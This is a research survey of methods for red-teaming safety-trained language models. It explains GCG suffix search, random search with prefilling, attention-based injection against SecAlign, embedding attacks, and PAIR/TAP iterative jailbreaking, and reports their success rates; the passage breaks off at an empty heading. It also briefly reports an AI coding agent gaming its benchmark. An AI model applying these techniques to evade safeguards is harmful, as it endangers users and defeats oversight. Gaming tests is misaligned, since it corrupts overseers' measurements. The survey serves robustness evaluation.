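# Comparing attackers used to estimate the worst-case vulnerability of safety-trained language models: reinforcement learning, gradient search, language-model search and human red-teamers

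## What an attack on a frozen model measures

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text, and companies adapt them into chatbots and software agents. As part of this work, developers use safety training to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual methods. Instruction tuning continues the model's training on tasks written as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback steers the model towards outputs that human raters prefer. Both methods work well on the messages people normally send, but they don't specifically prepare the model for someone who searches for an input on which the training fails.

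Red-teaming is attacking a model to learn how it can fail. In its simplest form, the model is frozen, so its weights stay fixed while an attacker proposes inputs meant to make it misbehave. The target is the frozen model together with any filters around it. Four kinds of attacker dominate the literature: programs that change a prompt piece by piece using gradients or output probabilities, language models that rewrite prompts, language models that learn to write attacks through reinforcement learning, and skilled people.

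Attacks also differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants help that safety training taught the target to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but an outsider places text in material the target reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to make the target follow the outsider's instructions. Those instructions may look harmless (forward this file, delete that calendar entry), so a model can be good at refusing dangerous questions and still follow injected instructions. Much of the comparative evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns prompt injection, and a success rate from one setting does not reliably predict the rate in the other.

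The result of an attack also depends on what the attacker can see. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and distinguished three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. A black-box attacker with probabilities can only send inputs, but sees the scores the target gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A text-only black-box attacker sees only the reply, which is the usual position of someone typing into a commercial chatbot.

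### The worst case and the lower bound

All these attackers are used to estimate the target's worst case. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines this quantity for image classifiers, which are programs that assign pictures to categories. For each test picture, the definition takes the largest error that any picture within a fixed small distance of it can cause, then averages these errors over the test pictures.

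The definition carries over to language models with little change. Take *n* test cases, each a harmful request or an injection goal, and let *A* be the set of inputs the attacker may send. Write *s<sub>i</sub>(x)* for the probability that input *x* makes the target fail on case *i*. The worst case is then

$$V(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sup_{x \in A} s_i(x)$$

where "sup" stands for the highest value that any permitted input achieves. Nobody can compute this directly. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different prompts of 20 tokens, and real prompts run much longer.

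An actual attacker *f* submits one particular input *f(i)* for each case and achieves

$$\hat V(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(f(i)) \le V(A)$$

The inequality holds term by term because no input can do better than the best one. Even a crude attacker therefore gives a valid lower bound on the target's vulnerability, as long as the counted successes are real. The bound remains valid when other attacks fail, and a better attacker can raise it.

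Uesato and colleagues called the failures that an attacker misses the model's "obscurity" to that attacker, and they found it to be large. One defence had kept a classifier 75% accurate under the attack its designers used, but a stronger attack reduced accuracy to zero. With another defence, accuracy fell from 75% to below 10%. The defences had mostly made the inputs that cause errors harder to find and had removed few of them.

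### What a success rate counts

Papers report an attacker's result as an attack success rate, or ASR, and the name hides an ambiguity. It can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases on which the attacker succeeds. Only the second fits the definition above. With several attempts per case the usual figure is ASR@k, the share of cases in which at least one of *k* attempts works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

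$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{at least one of } k \text{ attempts on case } i \text{ succeeds}]$$

and point out that it is a fraction of goals, whatever the number of responses behind it.

The two readings can differ greatly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 prompt-injection attempts against 13 models. Only 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, but every model failed at least some of the time. A worst-case estimate depends on the attempts that worked, even if thousands of others failed.

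ASR@k also can't be compared directly with single-attempt ASR. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) critiques a published jailbreak comparison in which one method scored 89% and a gradient attack 31% on the same Llama 2 model. The first method sampled 392 responses per request under various settings and counted the request as broken if at least one response passed. The gradient attack got one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the two scores don't show which method is stronger. When a target's replies vary at random, ASR@k is a lower bound on the success rate the best possible attacker could achieve in *k* tries, so it must be reported with *k*.

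### Several attackers together

Each attacker gives a lower bound on the model's worst-case vulnerability, so a researcher can combine the results of attackers with the same permitted inputs by counting a test case as broken if any of them broke it.

| Attacker | Cases broken | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| First program | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| Second program | 3, 4 | 20% |
| Human | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 50% |
| Union of all three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 70% |

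The union shows that the target is vulnerable on at least 70% of the cases, more than any one attacker's results show. This is well below the sum of the three attackers' rates because they broke some of the same cases. The second program adds nothing to the union, since the first program also broke case 3 and the human also broke case 4. The first program has a lower ASR than the human but adds cases 2 and 3, which the human missed. An attacker's value to the union depends on which cases it breaks that the others do not, and its own ASR does not measure that. No attacker broke cases 8, 9 or 10, so it remains unknown whether the target is vulnerable on them.

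The practice is older than language-model attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks on image classifiers and ran them against more than 50 published models. In all but one case, a version of the ensemble that used slightly more compute produced lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had claimed.

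For jailbreaks, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports the share of 100 harmful requests on which at least one setting of an attack succeeded. In one attack, a language model revises a prompt after each refusal, following one of three persuasion templates. Against the open model Mistral-7B, the best template succeeded on 69% of requests, and the three together succeeded on 88%. Another attack teaches the target a cipher and asks the question in code. Against Llama-3.1-8B, its best setting succeeded on 17% of requests, and all 36 settings together succeeded on 43%. Some of that gain could come just from having 36 tries at each request, so it doesn't cleanly measure how much the settings differ.

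Results can differ even more between attackers of different kinds. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares a genetic search, which breeds and mutates prompts, with an attacker driven by a language model on several jailbreak safeguards. Against a refusal-priming prompt, the genetic search succeeded in 75% of cases and the language model in 7%. Against a guard, the genetic search succeeded in 3% and the language model in about 19%, with 55 breaches that only the language model found and 6 that only the genetic search found. The genetic search used a median of 720 candidate evaluations per request and the language model used 24, so the first gap may be mostly due to the extra evaluations. They cannot explain the second gap, because there the language model did better with fewer. Testing with the genetic search alone would have made the guard look like the strongest safeguard of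 the set.

### Why a failed attack proves little

When an attacker finds nothing, either the target is robust or the attacker is weak, and the result alone doesn't show which. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found that two of the best text attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, made the safety-trained chatbot Vicuna produce toxic words in at most 8% of cases. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they built a test with known answers. They fed the small model GPT-2 up to a million short token sequences per case and noted those that led it to produce some rare next token. Then they used the two attacks to search for any input that produced the same token.

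Brute force had already found a solution to every test case. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. When the attacks could alter ten times as many tokens, these figures rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. Vicuna's good results were therefore almost no evidence that it was safe.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a failed attack should count as evidence of safety, based on how often the same procedure would succeed against a vulnerable model and against an acceptable one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine, but if they are 90% and 85%, the factor is only 1.5. ARCA solves 11.1% of cases that have a solution and none that lack one. By the same arithmetic, a failed ARCA attack is weak evidence, because it cuts the odds that a solution exists by only about a ninth.

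Kaur also warns that a red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. Independent trials support a statistical claim, but a narrower one than people tend to assume. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful output, the failure rate on prompts drawn the same way is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. This bounds the average failure rate on such prompts but not the worst case, which concerns inputs someone would have to search for.

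A jailbreak evaluation by the research institute AI4I (2026) found a wide difference between fixed and adaptive attacks on recent models. Fixed disguises such as ciphers, split-up requests and role-play framings succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each of two frontier models. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after each refusal, and these usually succeeded within one or two rewrites. An evaluator who used only the fixed disguises could have reported almost no failures in 50,000 attempts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how red-teaming regularly misses failures before release, which leaves companies to decide what to do with only partial assurance.

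### When two bounds are comparable

Two lower bounds describe the same worst case only if the test cases and the permitted inputs match. Small differences in the permitted inputs can affect the result more than anything else. In the 2023 experiments, ARCA made LLaMA, a chat model without safety training, produce toxic words 61% of the time when the attacker's tokens came after the user's question, but 2% of the time when the same number of tokens came before it.

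A multi-turn attacker spreads the attack over several messages in one conversation, so it searches a larger set of inputs than a single-prompt attacker. That set includes single prompts, which are conversations of one message, so the multi-turn worst case is at least as high. A higher multi-turn ASR therefore does not by itself mean the search was better. Longer conversations can also give the attacker more attempts. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) defines a success rate "within T turns", which counts each turn as an attempt, whereas the standard measure counts only the last reply.

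White-box access makes the search easier but does not change the worst case, as long as the attacker can send only the same messages as a black-box attacker. White-box successes therefore count in full towards the bound. But if a white-box attacker does better than a black-box one, the reason may be its access rather than its method.

Test cases need to be checked as well as matched. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten political requests in a widely used set of "harmful" requests. The original study had reported jailbreak rates above 80% for that category on two OpenAI models. An answer would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests. Seven others were borderline, and two were plainly allowed.

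### The loop that all four attackers share

Nasr and colleagues describe most successful attacks as the same four-step loop: propose candidate inputs, score how close each comes to success, select the most promising, and update whatever produces the next candidates.

- A gradient attacker proposes token changes that the target's gradients favour, scores them by how likely they make a harmful reply, keeps the best and starts again from there.
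- A language-model searcher writes or mutates prompts, scores the target's replies, and puts the best prompts and their scores in front of the model that writes the next batch.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker samples prompts from a language model, turns the target's replies into rewards, and changes that model's own weights so that high-scoring prompts become more likely.
- A human writes a message, reads the reply, keeps the ideas that seemed to work and revises their picture of the target.

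An attack is adaptive when someone designs or tunes this loop against the particular defence under test. By the same lower-bound argument, Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence is not robust if an adaptive attack by any kind of attacker defeats it.

### Image classifiers and language models

For image classifiers, gradient search was fairly clearly the attacker to use, and people could not compete with it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that most papers proposing a defence soon turned out to be wrong, and gradient search usually exposed the errors. Pixels vary almost continuously, so a program can follow the gradient in small steps towards an image that the classifier gets wrong. Croce and Hein used 100 steps per run, and their fastest attack needed only one forward and one backward pass through the network at each step.

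Gradients are a poorer guide for attacks on text, because tokens are discrete and changing one word can alter a reply in ways that gradients predict badly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, add that the goal is also vaguer. A program can optimise for "misclassify this picture while changing no pixel by more than 8/255", but not for "produce something harmful, using any text at all". They judged that manual attacks still beat automated ones at finding worst-case inputs to language models.

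The 2023 experiments show that much of the difficulty comes from the medium. Carlini and colleagues also attacked chatbots that accept pictures, adjusting the picture by gradient for at most 500 steps. They got toxic output from four models every time, while the text attacks that year failed on nine out of ten cases with known solutions.

Human attackers stayed ahead of automated ones for some time. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected set of prompt-injection scenarios, and their human participants succeeded on 100%. However, the human figure counts a success by any entrant in a competition with more than 500 participants, whereas the 69% comes from one program, so part of the gap may come from the number of attackers rather than human skill.

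## Token-level search using gradients or output probabilities

ARCA and GBDA, which missed most of the known solutions in Carlini and colleagues' 2023 test, both search for individual tokens. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a token-level attack that worked much better, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG is a white-box jailbreak attack that leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix of about 20 tokens, which a program changes one token at a time. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish.

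### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient works

The program needs a number to minimise, but no simple formula measures whether a reply is harmful. Zou and colleagues therefore write an opening that agrees to the request and restates it ("Sure, here is how to..."), then search for a suffix that makes this opening likely, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The opening restates the request because a suffix could make a bare "Sure" likely just by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

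Write *x* for the whole prompt including the suffix, and *y\** for the desired opening, which has *H* tokens. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(y^*_j \mid x,\, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{j-1})$$

A loss of zero would mean that the target is certain to begin with that opening.

To find promising changes, GCG uses the way a model reads tokens. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token, which is 1 for the token present and 0 for all others. The model uses the list to look up the token's embedding, a vector of learned numbers. Real text allows only zeros and ones, but the arithmetic also works for fractions, so the program can compute how the loss would change if the entry for token *v* at position *i* grew slightly:

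$$g_{i,v} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{i,v}} = E_v \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i}$$

Here *E<sub>v</sub>* is the embedding of *v*, and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding now at position *i*. The estimated loss after a complete swap is then

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{i \leftarrow v}) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + g_{i,v} - g_{i,x_i}$$

Each step of the attack runs as follows, with Zou and colleagues' settings in brackets.

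1. The program computes the gradient for every suffix position.
2. At each position it shortlists the *k* tokens with the most negative gradient (256 tokens at each of 20 positions, or 5,120 possible swaps).
3. It samples some of these swaps at random (512), each of which changes a single token.
4. It runs every resulting prompt through the model and computes the exact loss.
5. It keeps the prompt with the lowest loss and starts again from there (500 times).

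Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens (*lamp*, *river*, *seven*, *green*, *stone*) and the suffix *lamp seven* has a loss of 4.0. The desired opening then has a probability of e<sup>−4</sup>, or 1.8%. With *k* = 2, the program uses the gradient to shortlist *river* and *green* for the first position, and *green* and *stone* for the second. It then samples three of these four swaps.

| New suffix | Loss predicted by the gradient | Exact loss |
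|---|---|---|
| river seven | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| lamp green | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| lamp stone | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The gradient ranks *lamp green* first, but the exact evaluation shows that this swap increases the loss. The program therefore keeps *lamp stone*, which raises the probability of the opening to 4.5%.

On 100 harmful requests, with a separate suffix for each, GCG succeeded on 99% against Vicuna-7B and 56% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. GBDA succeeded on 4% and 0%. AutoPrompt, an older method that chooses one position in advance and tries replacements only there, succeeded on 95% and 45%. On the harder task of forcing Llama-2 to output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 57% of strings and AutoPrompt on 3%.

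Zou and colleagues also optimised one suffix on 25 requests together, and it worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama-2. Suffixes optimised for each request individually worked on 56%. The two sets of requests differ, but the individual searches had probably missed many working suffixes, so 56% was a loose lower bound on the model's vulnerability.

### Random search on output probabilities

A similar search can run without gradients if the target reveals token probabilities. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) describes a search that starts with a 25-token suffix. Each iteration changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and keeps the change if it makes a word such as "Sure" more likely as the first token of the reply. The search has a limit of 10,000 iterations and 10 restarts.

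The attack's success depends on more than the random search. The researchers first wrote a prompt template by hand, adapted it for some of the targets, and placed each harmful request inside it. They also used a suffix that worked on an easy request as the starting point for a harder one, which they call self-transfer. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the template alone succeeded on none of 50 requests. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, and adding self-transfer raised it to 100%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone succeeded on every request.

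These results are dated, since the targets are from 2023 and 2024, but they were striking at the time. The attack reached 100% success on many models, including Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and R2D2, which its developers had trained against GCG. A person wrote the template, however, so the scores reflect both human work and automated search. For Anthropic's Claude models, which did not reveal token probabilities, Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply for it. Prefilling also reached 100%, but it enlarges the set of permitted inputs, so the figure is a lower bound for a different worst case.

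### How much the gradient helps

If random changes can do so well, the gradient may add little. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) tested this for prompt injection by comparing GCG with a copy that shortlisted tokens at random. Both versions ran on the same 50 cases, with the same starting suffixes, number of steps and number of candidates. Either version could do much better than the other in a single run, but averaged over five starts per case, the difference was close to zero.

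Jailbreak experiments give more support to using gradients. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison on 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, and random swaps consistently did worst. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 attacks at equal compute on a neutral task, forcing a model to output ten random tokens. GCG finished with an average loss of 4.43, compared with 12.33 for a version of Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search. However, the benchmark had removed that method's template and specially chosen starting strings, which provided much of its strength. The comparison therefore shows that gradients help with pure optimisation, but not that GCG is the stronger jailbreak attack.

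The shortlist can be useful even though most of its predictions are poor. *ADAPT* (2026) examines the same gradient estimate on a related problem, finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. The estimate was noisy, and it favoured some common tokens while undervaluing others that would have helped, but its top ranks occasionally contained exceptionally good candidates. GCG computes the exact loss of every sampled swap, so it can benefit from one good candidate among hundreds of bad ones. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this tolerance for poor predictions. It replaces the true gradient with a prediction that takes less compute, and still uses the exact loss to make the final choice.

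Some of the error arises because a token's score depends on both the direction and the distance of its embedding from the current token's. A distant token can therefore score well even if most of the move is in a direction that doesn't lower the loss. *TAO-Attack* (2026) ranks tokens by direction first and distance second, which raised success rates and reduced the number of iterations.

### Better objectives

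GCG can also fail when its search succeeds, because a model can start with the agreeable opening GCG optimizes for and still give a harmless answer. Geisler and colleagues show an attack on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B that made the desired opening more than 60% likely, but the model then completed its answer harmlessly. Further reducing the loss on that opening would not necessarily bring the attack closer to a jailbreak.

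Geisler and colleagues replace the opening with the quantity that an evaluator cares about, the expected harmfulness of the reply:

$$\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(y)]$$

*R(y)* is a judge model's harmfulness score for reply *y*, between 0 and 1. The program cannot average over all possible replies, so at each step it uses up to four: a fixed example that starts in the desired way, a random reply, the reply produced by always choosing the most likely token, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. It then looks for changes to the prompt's tokens that make the more harmful of these replies more likely and the others less likely. The estimator, REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning, but the attack changes only the prompt and does not train an attacker model.

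The table shows the share of 200 requests on which each version succeeded. The requests come from HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark.

| Target | GCG, agreeable opening | GCG, expected harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

The circuit-breaker defence trains a model to derail its own output when that output turns harmful. With better starting examples, taken from successful attacks on the undefended model, attacks using the new objective succeeded against this defence on 50% of the requests on which the undefended model had already failed.

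The same judge guided the search and decided whether it had succeeded, so some of the gain could come from fooling the judge. But when Geisler and colleagues applied their objective to another optimiser, with a different judge guiding the search, success still rose from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B and from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B, so most of the improvement is probably real. The choice of objective mattered more than the gradient, since random swaps selected by expected harmfulness beat ordinary GCG by a large margin.

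A new objective has also improved prompt-injection attacks. SecAlign is a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions inside the data it reads, and in its developers' tests GCG succeeded close to 0% of the time. Pandya and colleagues attacked it through attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Their attack first searches for tokens that concentrate the model's attention on the injected instruction, then runs ordinary GCG starting from those tokens. With 25 tokens to choose, it succeeded on 57.5% of 40 cases against a protected Llama-3-8B, compared with 32.5% for GCG alone. Against a protected Mistral-7B, the rates were 77.5% and 57.5%.

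Raising the token limit from 20 to 35 also increased the success rate of GCG alone on the protected Llama model from 12.5% to 45%. The higher limit permits more inputs, so the worst case itself may also have risen. But someone who controls a web page has no reason to stop at 20 tokens, and the developers' near-zero result depended partly on that limit.

### Better optimisers, including some designed by AI

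*Claudini* describes giving AI coding agents the 33 existing attacks and their results, and asking for a better attack. The agent writes a new search algorithm rather than the attack strings themselves, tests it with a fixed amount of compute, reads the result and tries again, typically about 100 times.

Agents developed one group of algorithms on the task of making three small open models output random tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist such attacks, trying to make it output one fixed word. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best older method, even after automatic tuning of that method's settings.

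A second experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The attack added a suffix to each of 40 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. The filter labelled 80% of the requests safe when the suffix came from the best new algorithm, and 48% when it came from the best older one. Getting past the filter is a step towards a jailbreak, but the model behind it would still have to answer, and the search had optimised the suffix only for the filter.

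Most of the agents' progress came from combining and tuning published ideas. Late in one run, an agent began to game the test, for example by trying many random seeds and starting from its previous best suffix. This improved its score on the practice case but not on held-out cases, so held-out results are essential when an agent designs the attack.

The strongest algorithms for prompt injection build on an approach that did very badly in 2023. They keep a weighted mixture of tokens at each position, adjust the weights by gradient, and gradually push each mixture towards a single real token. GBDA, which used mixtures, was also among the weaker attacks on *Claudini*'s neutral task. Newer versions of the approach are better at converting the mixtures back into real tokens. For example, *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues,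 2025) uses an update rule that keeps the weights positive and summing to one throughout.

*Claudini* reduced GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26 by automatically tuning its settings, without changing the algorithm. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, found that when GCG searches for one suffix that works on many requests, it can keep improving on requests that are already easy and neglect the hard ones, because it minimises the average loss. Their version gives weight to the hard requests and to the number of requests covered, and it runs several short searches before continuing the promising ones. It raised success rates for several GCG-based attacks and took less time.

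### Whether gradient search deserves its reputation

Gradient search has a poor reputation among people who test defences. GCG scored low in a comparison by Scale AI. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly in text, but their own experiment gives little support for that advice. They used standard GCG on only one of the 12 defences they tested, RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks. GCG reached an ASR of 96% on HarmBench requests, compared with 98% for their reinforcement-learning attacker. RPO may have been easy to break, since the attacks that worked against it looked no different from those that work on undefended models.

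Low scores often come from weak versions of the method. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests to a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% with one billion, and only 4.0% with GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion. This is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that larger models are more robust to gradient attacks, because the three models differ in much more than size and the attack evaluated only 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, about a thirteenth as many in total as Zou and colleagues used. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers, so an agreeable opening may be a poor target for the attack. The attacks on OpenAI's filter of the same size did far better when they aimed to make the filter skip its reasoning and go straight to a "safe" verdict. A filter's verdict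 is easier to force than a harmful answer, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the 4.0% is more likely due to a weak attack than to a robust model.

Gradient search with access to the weights is now considerably stronger than its reputation suggests. The best evidence comes from prompt injections that aim for a fixed output, where the loss measures exactly what the attacker wants. For jailbreaks, the loss is still a proxy for the attacker's goal or depends on a judge, and even the improved attacks failed on 27% of requests to the undefended Llama 3 8B.

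### Targets that hide their weights

Developers of many commercial models withhold both the weights and the token probabilities. An outside attacker can still optimise a suffix on open models and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed model. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on the open model families Vicuna and Guanaco, then sent them to commercial chatbots with 388 harmful requests. One suffix succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5, 29.1% to GPT-4 and 1.8% to Claude 2. When they tried four strings per request and counted any success, the rates rose to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%.

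The large differences are probably partly due to the open models. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations, so it may share weaknesses with OpenAI's models. Optimising for longer did not reliably improve transfer, which rose during the first half of a run and then declined as the suffix became too specialised for the models it was optimised on.

A failed transfer is very weak evidence about the target's worst case. Zou and colleagues' strings worked on 2.1% of requests to Claude 2, but Andriushchenko and colleagues later broke Claude 2.0 on all 50 of their requests by prefilling its responses. The two studies used different requests and allowed different inputs, but nobody could have inferred that weakness from the first result. People could also improve on the strings' results. One of Zou's co-authors spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that still failed on GPT-3.5,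 and got nearly all of them to work.

### Attacks on continuous embeddings

Some attacks avoid the problem of discrete text by changing the embeddings directly. *MixAT* (2025) defines the task as finding a small change *δ* to the prompt's embeddings *E(x)* that makes a harmful reply *y\** as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ \log p(y^* \mid E(x) + \delta)$$

The program can follow the gradient smoothly, as it would with an image. But a user can only type tokens, and the vectors between token embeddings don't correspond to any text.

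Rounding each vector to the nearest real token usually breaks the attack. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) explains that rounding moves the vectors further than the attack can tolerate. In tests described in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), changes to the embeddings substantially altered the model's representations, but rounding the changed embeddings returned the original text. PEZ, an older method, rounds at every step to keep the search close to real tokens. It succeeded on only 11% of individual requests to Vicuna in Zou and colleagues' tests, and *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) also reports poor results with it for jailbreaks.

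A successful embedding attack therefore does not raise the lower bound for typed inputs. An attacker who may use any vectors can reproduce every typed prompt of the same length, so the worst case over embeddings is at least as high as the worst case over text, and could be much higher. If the vectors must stay within a small distance of the original prompt, most typed suffixes are excluded, and the worst case over embeddings could be lower than the worst case over text.

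The attack is practical against open-weight models because anyone who runs the model can feed it vectors. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) presents a version that changes the embeddings of the request's tokens and leaves the visible text untouched. Someone with that access could also retrain the model to stop refusing, so the attack adds limited danger.

Embedding attacks can still help predict how a model will fare against typed ones. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) compared them with a combination of six jailbreak attacks on 33 open models, most of them small, using 300 harmful requests. The two success rates had a linear correlation of 0.87, though an embedding attack took about 5 seconds per request and the combination took 1,731. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for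 LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the connection. It proves, for a simplified kind of language model, that training against larger embedding changes lowers an upper bound on the model's error under typed attacks.

Beyer and colleagues also sent the harmful requests unchanged, which took about a second each. This rarely succeeded, but with at least 50 requests it predicted how the models ranked by robustness better than the embedding attack did, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across model families.

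## Iterative search by a language model

A language model can attack another model much as a person would in a chat, by writing a prompt, reading the reply and trying to write a better prompt. The attacker's weights stay fixed, so everything it learns about the target has to fit in its context, the text it receives before writing the next attempt. The method needs only black-box access to the target's text replies and, unlike GCG, it produces readable prompts rather than gibberish.

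### One line of refinement

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version, a jailbreak attack named Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*.

1. The attacker model receives a harmful request and instructions to write a prompt that will make the target answer it. The instructions suggest one of three approaches: role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority.
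2. The target answers the prompt as the start of a new conversation, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. A judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the attacker receives its own prompt, the reply and the score. It writes a short assessment of what to improve, then a revised prompt.

Only the attacker sees the history, so PAIR is a single-prompt attack however long the search lasts. Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate lines of refinement per request, each with at most three attempts, for a maximum of 90 queries. With the open model Mixtral as attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2-7B and 0% against Claude 2.1. Successful attacks took an average of 10 queries against Vicuna and 24 against GPT-4, whereas GCG used about 256,000 per request.

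PAIR's success depends partly on human-written examples of jailbreak prompts in its instructions. In a separate test on Vicuna, removing these examples lowered the success rate from 93% to 76%, while removing the written self-assessment lowered it only to 87%. The search also relied heavily on role-play, which alone accounted for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna.

The 4% success rate on Llama-2-7B was a very loose lower bound on the model's vulnerability, since Andriushchenko and colleagues later jailbroke it on every request they tried, using a prompt template and random search.

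### A tree with pruning

An attacker that follows a single line of refinement can commit early to a bad idea. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR to explore several revisions at once. In its jailbreak attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes four variations of every prompt it is working on. Before any are sent to the target, an evaluator model discards variations that have strayed from the original request for harmful information. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores its replies from 1 to 10, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. The search runs for up to ten rounds.

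The table compares the two attacks on 50 harmful requests, with Vicuna-13B as attacker and GPT-4 as judge. The average number of queries per request is in brackets.

| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% (39.6) | 90% (28.8) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% (47.1) | 84% (22.5) |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40.3) | 94% (16.2) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) |

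GPT-4 also guided the search, so it may have favoured TAP's prompts. When the researchers labelled the replies by hand, without knowing which attack had produced them, TAP's lead on GPT-4 Turbo shrank to 18 percentage points (76% against 58%). TAP still led on every target except Vicuna, where the two were nearly level, and Llama-2, where both did badly.

Most of the improvement came from branching. Without it, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues ran the reduced version 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run succeeded. Pruning mainly saved queries. Without it, TAP needed 55.4 queries instead of 22.5. Its success rate also fell, to 72%, probably because off-topic prompts took up places among the ten that were kept.

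### A store of strategies

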